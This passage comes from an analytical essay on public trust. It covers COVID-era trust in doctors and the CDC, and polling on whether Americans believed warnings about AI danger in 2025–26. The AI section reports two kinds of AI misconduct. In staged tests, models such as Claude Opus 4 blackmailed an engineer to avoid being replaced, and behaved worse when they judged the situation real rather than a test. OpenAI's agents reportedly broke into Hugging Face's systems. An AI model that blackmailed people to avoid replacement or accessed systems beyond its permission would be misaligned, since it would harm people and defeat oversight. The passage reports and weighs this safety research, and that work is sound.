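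Part of the fall may come from a change in the survey's wording. Until August 2022, the survey asked about trust to do the right thing in handling the pandemic. After that, it asked about trust to do what is right in general. When Perlis and colleagues put both versions to 4,001 people, the answers were similar but not identical. The figures also count only the highest level of trust. Among about 50,000 people surveyed in spring and summer 2023, 42% trusted doctors and hospitals a lot, another 47% had some trust, and only 3% had none.

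After adjusting for age, income, education and similar factors, people with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals had about five times the odds of being vaccinated as people with none. Adjusting for political party made little difference. The odds were still about twice as high after also adjusting for trust in scientists and in people generally. Because vaccination might have made people more trusting, the researchers also followed unvaccinated people from one survey to the next. Those with high trust in doctors and hospitals were more likely to have been vaccinated by the next survey.

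Perlis and colleagues asked 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals to explain why, and used a language model to sort the answers. The most common complaint, from 35%, was that they put money before patients. Another 27.5% mentioned poor care or negligence, and 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas. Most of these people doubted doctors' good intentions or ability for reasons that predated the pandemic, and better messages about a virus would not have addressed those reasons.

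Party also mattered for vaccination, though not always in the same direction. In Pew surveys, the share of Democrats willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 79% in May 2020 to 58% in September, when Trump was suggesting that one might be ready before the election. It rose to 69% in November, after Biden won and the first trial results came out. By late August 2021, 86% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had received at least one dose.

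Registered Republicans then began to die at higher rates than registered Democrats. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) linked death records to 2017 voter files in Florida and Ohio and estimated how many people would have died without the pandemic. Until the end of March 2021, the parties did not differ significantly. After vaccines became available to all adults, deaths were 25.8% above the expected number among Republicans and 18.1% above it among Democrats. Republicans' excess death rate was therefore 7.7 percentage points higher, a gap equal to 43% of the Democrats' excess rate.

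The timing of the gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats suggests that vaccination made a difference, and the gap was larger in counties where fewer people were vaccinated. But Wallace and colleagues did not know which individuals had been vaccinated or what they died of. The gap was mainly in Ohio. In Florida it was smaller and generally not statistically significant. Over the pandemic as a whole, Democrats aged 65 to 74 had a higher excess death rate than Republicans of the same age.

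*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, before most people could get vaccinated, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. Democratic-leaning cities had suffered most in the first months, however, so a comparison over the whole year could hide both differences. County figures also can't show whether the people who died were Republicans.

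Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, followed Americans born mostly between 1976 and 1982 and found that conservatives died at higher rates than liberals in 2020–2022. The gap was concentrated in causes such as cancer, heart disease and stroke, which suggests that Wallace and colleagues may have measured differences that had little to do with the vaccine. The gap arose partly because less healthy people had become more conservative. Elder and O'Brian also found that people on the right trusted their own doctors less and were less willing to seek care for problems unrelated to COVID-19. They don't claim to have shown that distrust caused the deaths, but distrust that begins with one politicised warning could plausibly spread to advice unrelated to politics.

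### Democrats lose trust in the CDC

Trump's second administration gave Democrats reasons to distrust the CDC too. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he dismissed every member of the committee that advises the agency on vaccines, and in August the White House fired the CDC's new director after less than a month. By January 2026, the government had cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

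Three pollsters have measured the effect, using different questions: Gallup (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*), the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (*Poll*, 2026) and KFF (2026).

| What the question measured | Dates compared | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 2024 and September 2026 | 19% to 32% | 65% to 20% | Adkins |
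| Trust in the CDC's health recommendations | Spring 2025 and spring 2026 | 63% to 67% | 92% to 34% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health |
| Trust in the CDC for reliable information about vaccines | September 2023 and January 2026 | 40% to 43% | 88% to 55% | KFF |

Democrats' trust in the CDC fell steeply on every measure, while Republicans' trust rose by much less. In Gallup's poll, 26% of adults now rate the CDC as excellent or good, down from 64% in 2019. Among Republicans, that share fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and the CDC has not regained most of the Republicans it lost. Republicans trust the agency on vaccines barely more under Kennedy than they did under Biden.

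Democrats who lost trust in the CDC may have been responding to what the agency did. A change of president usually shifts trust in government, but in spring 2025, with Trump already in office, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations. Their trust fell after the administration had replaced people at the agency and changed its advice, so the drop doesn't look like an automatic reaction to the election. Some Republicans in 2021 could also have been responding to the agency's actions.

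Kennedy predicted that the new childhood vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about the change, 53% told KFF it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. In the Harvard poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations. KFF's president, Drew Altman, said the country was left "without a trusted national voice on vaccines", according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*.

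Distrust of the CDC has not spread to everything it recommends. In January 2026, at least eight in ten supporters of each party were confident that the measles and polio vaccines are safe for children. For the COVID-19 vaccine, 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident. Most parents have decades of experience with the older vaccines, through their own families and others, and don't depend on what an agency tells them this year. People also trust their state (66%) and local (70%) health departments more than the CDC, although both figures fell by more than ten points in a year.

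### Reasons for doubt

Some of the distrust was a response to real failures. In March 2021, Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, said on television that "vaccinated people do not carry the virus". Within days, the agency said the evidence wasn't clear. The original trials had mainly measured whether the vaccines prevented illness, not whether they prevented transmission. That July, President Biden told an audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, while the Delta variant was infecting many of them. Vaccination still greatly reduced the risk of death, but people who had heard a stronger promise could see that it was false.

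Officials also presented some rules as better founded than they were. Fauci told congressional investigators in January 2024 that the six-foot distancing rule "sort of just appeared". In June 2020, more than 1,000 health workers and experts signed a letter supporting protests against racism despite the risk of infection, arguing that racism was itself a threat to health. They said their support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders. A conservative whose church had closed could reasonably conclude that the signatories' politics had affected their advice.

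The rules also did harm that their defenders were slow to acknowledge. Many American schools stayed closed for most of a year, and eighth-graders' average score on the national mathematics test fell by eight points between 2019 and 2022. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health during the pandemic, said in 2023 that public health officials "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life", and none to the disruption of people's lives. He called this a mistake, an admission that went against his own interest but came too late to change the rules.

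The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee go further in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that planning documents from before the pandemic contained serious doubts about many of these measures, and that experts who raised the same doubts in 2020 met hostility instead of an answer. They also point out that Democratic-led states kept stricter rules for longer but had similar death rates to Republican-led states until vaccines arrived. The rules may still have helped, since states differed in when the virus reached them and in how crowded they were, and people often changed their behaviour without an order. Wallace and colleagues cite experiments and other studies in which masks and limits on gatherings reduced transmission. But Macedo and Lee's evidence does mean that someone who doubted the value of long school closures in 2020 was not simply rejecting science.

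Those failures justified doubting particular claims more than rejecting everything health officials said. Regulators and hospitals in many countries, under governments of the left and the right, concluded from their own records that vaccines prevented deaths, so the evidence did not depend on the CDC's word. A person who had caught American officials overstating the case for masks or school closures still had good reason to get vaccinated, but had to find it in sources other than those officials.

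## Were reports of dangerous AI behaviour believed in 2025 and 2026?

Most Americans took the danger seriously, although few of them trusted the people warning about it. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, 73% of respondents said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many Americans had already been worried for years, so the warnings can't explain all of this concern. Since 2023, liberals have become much more worried but conservatives have not, and the parties are now divided on a subject they hardly disagreed about in 2025.

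### A staged blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of a test on Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to company emails. The emails indicated that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. In the version of the test where the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, the model still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

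Anthropic explained in the same document that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or acceptance. When the model had more choices, it usually preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", was accurate, but someone who read no further could have thought that a chatbot had threatened a real person.

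A month later, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. Anthropic said it knew of no comparable case in real use. It also released its code, so outsiders could repeat the experiment on publicly available models, which is rarely possible with evidence of this kind.

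Perhaps for that reason, critics mostly accepted that the models had produced the threats and argued about what they meant. Benj Edwards, a journalist at Ars Technica, objected in August 2025 to coverage that treated the results of contrived tests as signs of intention. He thought it more accurate to call them engineering failures, which can still be dangerous. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on scheming by AI models with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and fewer words that imply human motives.

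In Anthropic's larger study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A sceptic can reply that a staged scenario reveals little about ordinary use if the model's behaviour depends so much on whether it concludes that the situation is real. A worried reader will notice that the model behaved worse when it concluded that the consequences were real. As with the contained nuclear breakdown in Plous's experiment, two people can accept the same report and disagree more after reading it.

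Despite the dispute, such tests were a standard part of the case for regulation by June 2026. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey by a group that works on AI policy, included models "deceiving evaluators and resisting shutdown in controlled tests" in its summary of that case. For the case against, it listed the fear that premature rules would sacrifice economic gains and give ground to China.

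### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first.

Anthropic visibly gave up sales, at least for a while, by restricting the model, and this made its warning more credible than a statement of concern alone. But outsiders couldn't tell how much revenue it was losing, and the restriction also advertised the model as extraordinarily powerful. Anyone who thought the advertising was worth more than the lost sales had good reason to discount the warning.

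The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Neither dismissing the whole announcement as marketing nor accepting all of it would therefore have matched the evidence.

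On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A supporter could say that the delay had given organisations time to fix their software and Anthropic time to build safeguards. A critic could say that the model held back in April as too dangerous to sell can't have been so dangerous if a similar one was on sale by June. The public had no easy way to tell who was right, as with any averted danger.

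### Disclosures and calls to slow down

The summer's first major disclosure was harder to dismiss as a staged test. In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers to share. The admission was embarrassing because OpenAI sells agents, and customers have to trust them with access to their own systems. Hugging Face also had its own records and interests, which made it harder for OpenAI to invent or exaggerate the story. The public usually has neither of these reasons to believe an evaluation result.

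More about the incident emerged over the following weeks. In mid-September, The Express Tribune, the Pakistani newspaper that published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), reported in a headline that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Late details can undermine a disclosure even if the company told the truth at first, because readers may wonder what else it has yet to find or reveal.

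*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on the pace of AI development, also came out that summer. Anthropic and Meta made disclosures too, with Anthropic's incident disclosure dated 30 July. Several embarrassing disclosures are stronger evidence than one, because a company has little reason to make its competitors' products look better by admitting faults in its own. They aren't fully independent evidence, though, since all the companies may benefit if people think AI is powerful.

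By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for the development of advanced AI to slow down, according to The Express Tribune. Company leaders wanted time for government regulation to catch up, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

These calls were a weaker admission than OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported something its agents had already done, whereas a leader who asks for a general slowdown gives up nothing until one happens. Anthropic had released a more capable model on 1 September. A company can reasonably answer that its competitors would overtake it if it stopped alone, and that a slowdown binding everyone would require a large sacrifice from it, but a sceptic could reply that it had not yet made that sacrifice.

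### What politicians made of it

American politicians were already arguing about AI companies' motives in 2025. In October, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the rules written to suit itself.) In November, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, believed the report and warned that AI would destroy people sooner than they thought unless regulating it became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

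Some security researchers objected instead that Anthropic's November disclosure gave too few technical details for others to check its account. Publishing more could have answered them, but it would have done little to persuade LeCun, who questioned the company's motives for warning people.

Republican senators again questioned the companies' motives in 2026, accusing them of rent-seeking, or using political influence to gain money or protection from competitors. The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can more easily afford the staff needed to comply with complicated safety rules than small ones can. Critics on the left were suspicious of the companies' finances. AI firms depend on investors, and a product that might endanger humanity sounds as if it might also earn enormous sums. On the day it reported the poll on human extinction, The Express Tribune also ran a headline about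 OpenAI eyeing a "$1.2 trillion funding round".

If either accusation is true, the companies benefit from alarm, and their warnings are weak evidence but still evidence. The accusations give even less reason to doubt the break-in at Hugging Face, because whether it happened is a question of fact. Even if the senators are right that the companies want rules that favour them, the companies could be exploiting a real danger to get those rules.

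President Trump dismissed the warnings about human extinction, and Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage. Not all Republicans agreed with him. Tech Brew (2025) described a growing split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies, and noted that 99 senators had voted down a moratorium in the summer of 2025 that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. Republican senator Josh Hawley was among the most persistent critics of AI companies and joined a Democrat in proposing federal testing of advanced models. In October 2025, Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

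Populists like Hawley took the danger more seriously because they distrusted the companies, while Sacks and LeCun treated distrust as a reason to take it less seriously. Polls suggest that Hawley's reasoning is more common among the public.

### How worried people were

In September, Public First asked 2,064 American adults, in a poll for Politico, how likely advanced AI was to eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. In a Quinnipiac University Poll of Americans the same month, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

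A poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders note that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

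The share of people who say they want to stop AI development depends heavily on the other answers offered. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was good enough already and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Many of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll may have wanted something between pausing and continuing.

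Worry has also grown in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September after a week of warnings. On 10 September, YouGov had asked Britons whether the end of all human life through AI was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect", a question reproduced in its *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026). This measures something different from the American questions about concern, because how much people worry about a disaster doesn't always match how likely they think it is.

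Answers to polls about human extinction shouldn't be read as considered probabilities. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same about nuclear weapons, and 25% said it about an alien invasion, which probably few of them seriously expected. People probably use such questions to express unease, or to be polite to a pollster who has raised the possibility.

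The bigger difficulty is that so many people were already worried before the summer of 2026. In a YouGov poll reported in August 2023, three years before the break-in at Hugging Face, about three-quarters of each party's supporters said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. A simple comparison with Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest no change, although YouGov asked about what could happen and Quinnipiac asked about concern.

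Repeated polls show little sign of a general turn against AI over the summer. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September, after the disclosures and warnings, the figure was 53%. In Gallup's longer-running polling on a similar question, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

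These questions are about everyday life, and a person could reasonably become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing her mind about whether a chatbot helps her at work. Still, if the summer's news had shocked people into seeing AI differently, Quinnipiac might have found more than a two-point change in the wrong direction. Public opinion of AI had soured over the previous year, when people were hearing more about jobs, data centres and children's use of chatbots.

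A poll for The Argument, an American magazine, suggests that the warnings did reach people. Between 29 May and 3 June, it found that about a quarter of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. In Politico's September poll, 37% of adults called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. The samples and wording differ too much to treat the rise of about ten points as real, but it is in the expected direction.

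### Fearing AI and distrusting those who warn about it

In Quinnipiac's survey, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have been both worried and distrustful.

One explanation is that distrust of AI companies makes the danger easier to believe, because someone who thinks a company is reckless and hungry for power can believe its products are dangerous without relying on the company's word. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, and 78% said the companies wanted to replace human workers. Majorities also credited the companies with better aims, such as making scientific and medical advances (71%).

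Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that one listener trusts the companies and thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. When the companies warn her, her estimate rises to 50%, because she regards them as honest and fairly accurate. A second listener thinks the companies profit from alarm, so he gives their warning little weight. But he also thinks they are careless and had already put the chance of danger at 40%, so he too ends up at 50%. A pollster who interviewed both afterwards would find them equally worried, although the warning raised her estimate by 40 percentage points and his by only 10.

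If many people are like the second listener, concern should have been high before the warnings and risen only a little after them. The 2023 poll and Quinnipiac's repeated question both fit that prediction, as does the kind of danger people fear. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. The summer's disclosures were about agents, but most respondents worried more about people, possibly including those who run the AI companies.

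Another explanation is that people believed AI leaders' warnings because they went against the leaders' own interests. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought that leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Yet only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had some or a lot of trust in these leaders. If the two polls are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans generally distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

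This is the most direct evidence so far that people can accept a warning despite general distrust. They may expect executives to lie about privacy or prices but still see no reason for executives to invent a threat to everyone's life, including their own.

However, sincerity is only part of credibility, since some people who think Amodei and Altman are sincere may also think they are wrong. The question was also about leaders' predictions, and none of these polls included a question about whether people believed OpenAI's account of the break-in. That would have been a better test, because others can check whether a break-in happened but can't yet check a forecast that humanity will end.

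The companies may have influenced people less than both explanations assume. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. On the danger of losing control of AI, he mentioned *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, and said, "People relate to that." After decades of such films, many people may not have needed an expert to suggest the idea.

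People could also learn about AI by using it, and many users were worried. In 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By August 2026, that pattern was much less clear. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. The earliest users may have been unusually interested in the technology and its risks.

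In the Rutgers surveys, the share of respondents who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and August 2026. People are more often angry at someone who has done wrong than at a natural hazard, so the rise fits the idea that part of the public's concern about AI is blame directed at those who make it.

### The new partisan gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would wipe out humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

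Surveys from 2025 show almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats in general concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found in June of that year that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was risky for society. Still, about half of the respondents rejected the view that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits.

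Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but Pew found the two parties equally concerned in 2025. They may have been in the middle of switching positions, since their answers to another question reversed at about the same time. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed, so the reversal doesn't show in the national total.

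Polls in September 2026 found political gaps of different sizes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), published in the same month as its report on liberals' worries, is based on a poll for The Economist. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The table brings these results together.

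| What people said | Date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Partisan gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% | 78% | 3, Republicans more worried | YouGov poll |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | 3, conservatives more worried | YouGov |
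| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1, Democrats more worried | Pew Research Center |
| AI is risky for society | 2025 | 85% | 84% | 1, Democrats more worried | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 2026, before July | 46% | 37% | 9, Democrats more worried | YouGov |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10, Harris voters more worried | The Express Tribune |
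| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | September 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17, liberals more worried | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22, Democrats more worried | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24, Democrats more worried | YouGov |

Only the YouGov question about the end of humanity appears twice with the same wording, so only that row can show change over time. It also compares liberals with conservatives, who tend to be further apart than Democrats and Republicans because the comparison leaves out moderates. The other rows suggest that the gap is real but smaller on whether a danger exists than on how serious it is or how fast companies should develop AI. A Republican may accept that AI could be disastrous and still want the United States to build it before China does.

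Some of the larger gaps between the parties probably reflect other worries, since "the risks of AI" could include electricity use and jobs as well as agents that escape control. Labow reports that the parties disagree about how much the government should prioritise minimising environmental harm from AI, but that similar shares of each think it very important to keep AI under human control, as do about eight in ten adults overall. The parties therefore still seem to largely agree about the danger closest to the summer's disclosures.

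Elite cues could explain the gap, since Trump dismissed warnings of extinction and championed the industry, and his supporters are less worried than his opponents. But conservatives' concern held steady, when it should have fallen if they were simply following him. Three in five Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 44% wanted a pause. His dismissal could have cancelled out a rise in concern that the incidents would otherwise have caused. Or conservatives may have been hearing conflicting messages from within their own party, with Trump playing down the risks while populists warned about them.

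The cue may have worked mainly on the president's opponents. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change suggested that Republicans became more sceptical partly because they heard Democrats' warnings. Democrats could likewise have become more afraid of AI because Trump was promoting it. If so, they should have become more negative about AI in general, not only more afraid of its most extreme dangers, and the Rutgers figures suggest that they did. Party cues in Washington can't be the full explanation, though, because worry also rose in Britain, where voters have no similar reason to side with or against an American president.

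The timing also makes it unlikely that the summer's incidents created the gap by themselves. Before July 2026, YouGov had already found Democrats nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology ending the human race. The question didn't mention AI, but most people were likely thinking of either AI or nuclear weapons. The disclosures probably widened a division that had begun to open the previous year.

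Distrust of the companies might also explain the 19-point rise in liberals' fear of extinction, because Democrats lost confidence in the companies while Republicans gained it. In Pew's surveys, though, Democrats' doubts about the companies grew by only six points between 2024 and 2026, which looks small by comparison. Their doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI grew by 20 points. People can come to see a technology as more dangerous without any new evidence about it if they stop believing that anyone competent is in charge of it.

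This last explanation fits the size and direction of the change among liberals better than the others, but the comparison is between different surveys and slightly different groups. Age could also explain some of the gap, because liberals are younger on average and young adults turned against AI more sharply than older adults in 2026. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would test whether those who lost faith in the regulator were the ones who became more afraid. If elite cues are responsible, the gap should instead be widest among people who follow politics closely, as happened with climate change.

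Neither party has yet gained a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. Many Americans therefore had no party they trusted to guide their views on AI, which gave other messengers more opportunity to influence them than on climate change.

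## Does believing a warning lead to action?

Most Americans think advanced AI could be dangerous and want rules for it, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to that summer's incidents. Few voters treat AI as a priority, so politicians can ignore the majority with little political risk, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises to binding rules. People who distrust AI companies want someone to control them, but people who distrust the government doubt that its rules will work.

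### Worried about AI, voting on something else

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people want dealt with. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still care more about the rent. In The Argument's poll, taken shortly before the summer's incidents, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put it among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, so most of the 6% probably had other concerns about AI, such as jobs.

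Jain argues that the danger from AI stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although around 60% in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of it. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they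 have experienced. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. All of this predates the 2026 incidents, and the paper openly aims to find messages that will get people to campaign.

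Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions decide policy more than the public does. A senator who blocks a popular rule loses few votes if few voters are paying attention, while the companies it would affect follow the issue constantly. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that such contests are uneven because a rule's costs may fall on a handful of firms, each with a strong reason to fight it, while its benefits are spread so thinly that hardly anyone has much reason to organise for it. The technology industry has already set up several super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to help candidates inclined to avoid AI regulation.

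AI is unusual in that company leaders have publicly asked for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored one of the state laws on AI safety, doubts that their lobbyists are acting on those requests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him on tech companies' "long history" of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

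### Why some disasters lead to laws

A dramatic event can suddenly draw attention to an obscure issue. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on an identifiable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. The timing matters because an industry that hears first can prepare its own account before its critics know what happened.

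Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that these events led to policy change only when someone was ready with a proposal. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation. Few people did the same after hurricanes, so Congress concentrated on relief for the victims.

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and television viewers could see the oil and the dead birds for themselves. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did little visible damage, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power could argue about what it meant. The regulator tightened its rules, but Congress reached no comparable agreement.

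The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was more like Three Mile Island. It was sudden and suggested worse could follow, but the victim was a company most voters had probably never heard of, and there was nothing to film. OpenAI also knew about it before the public did. More details came out gradually. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal warnings months before any of its models broke into anyone else's systems.

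Many people did advocate for action, though. Semafor reported that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that by October campaigners had also launched Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Two kinds of distrust

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found that countries where people trust one another less have more government regulation. One of their measures was the number of steps needed to open a business. The pattern also held for trust in companies and for rules on employment.

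In their explanation, some businesses can profit by harming others, for instance by polluting or selling shoddy goods. The less people expect business owners to behave decently, the more they want the state to step in, even if they think officials are corrupt, because a bribed inspector may still be better than none. Heavy regulation then gives people less reason to become trustworthy, since honest entrepreneurs have to get past the same officials. A country can therefore get stuck with both high distrust and heavy regulation. The economists found support for this in formerly communist countries, where trust fell and demand for state control rose during the transition to markets.

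A correlation between countries can't show how a particular American will react to a particular AI company, and rules on opening a shop are a long way from rules on testing a model. But the theory makes a surprising prediction that does fit American opinion on AI: people should want regulation even if they have little faith in the regulator. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In Pew's February survey, 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If the two samples are comparable, at least 53% of Americans hold both views. (Some may have liked the word "independent" because it seemed to promise standards that politicians wouldn't control.)

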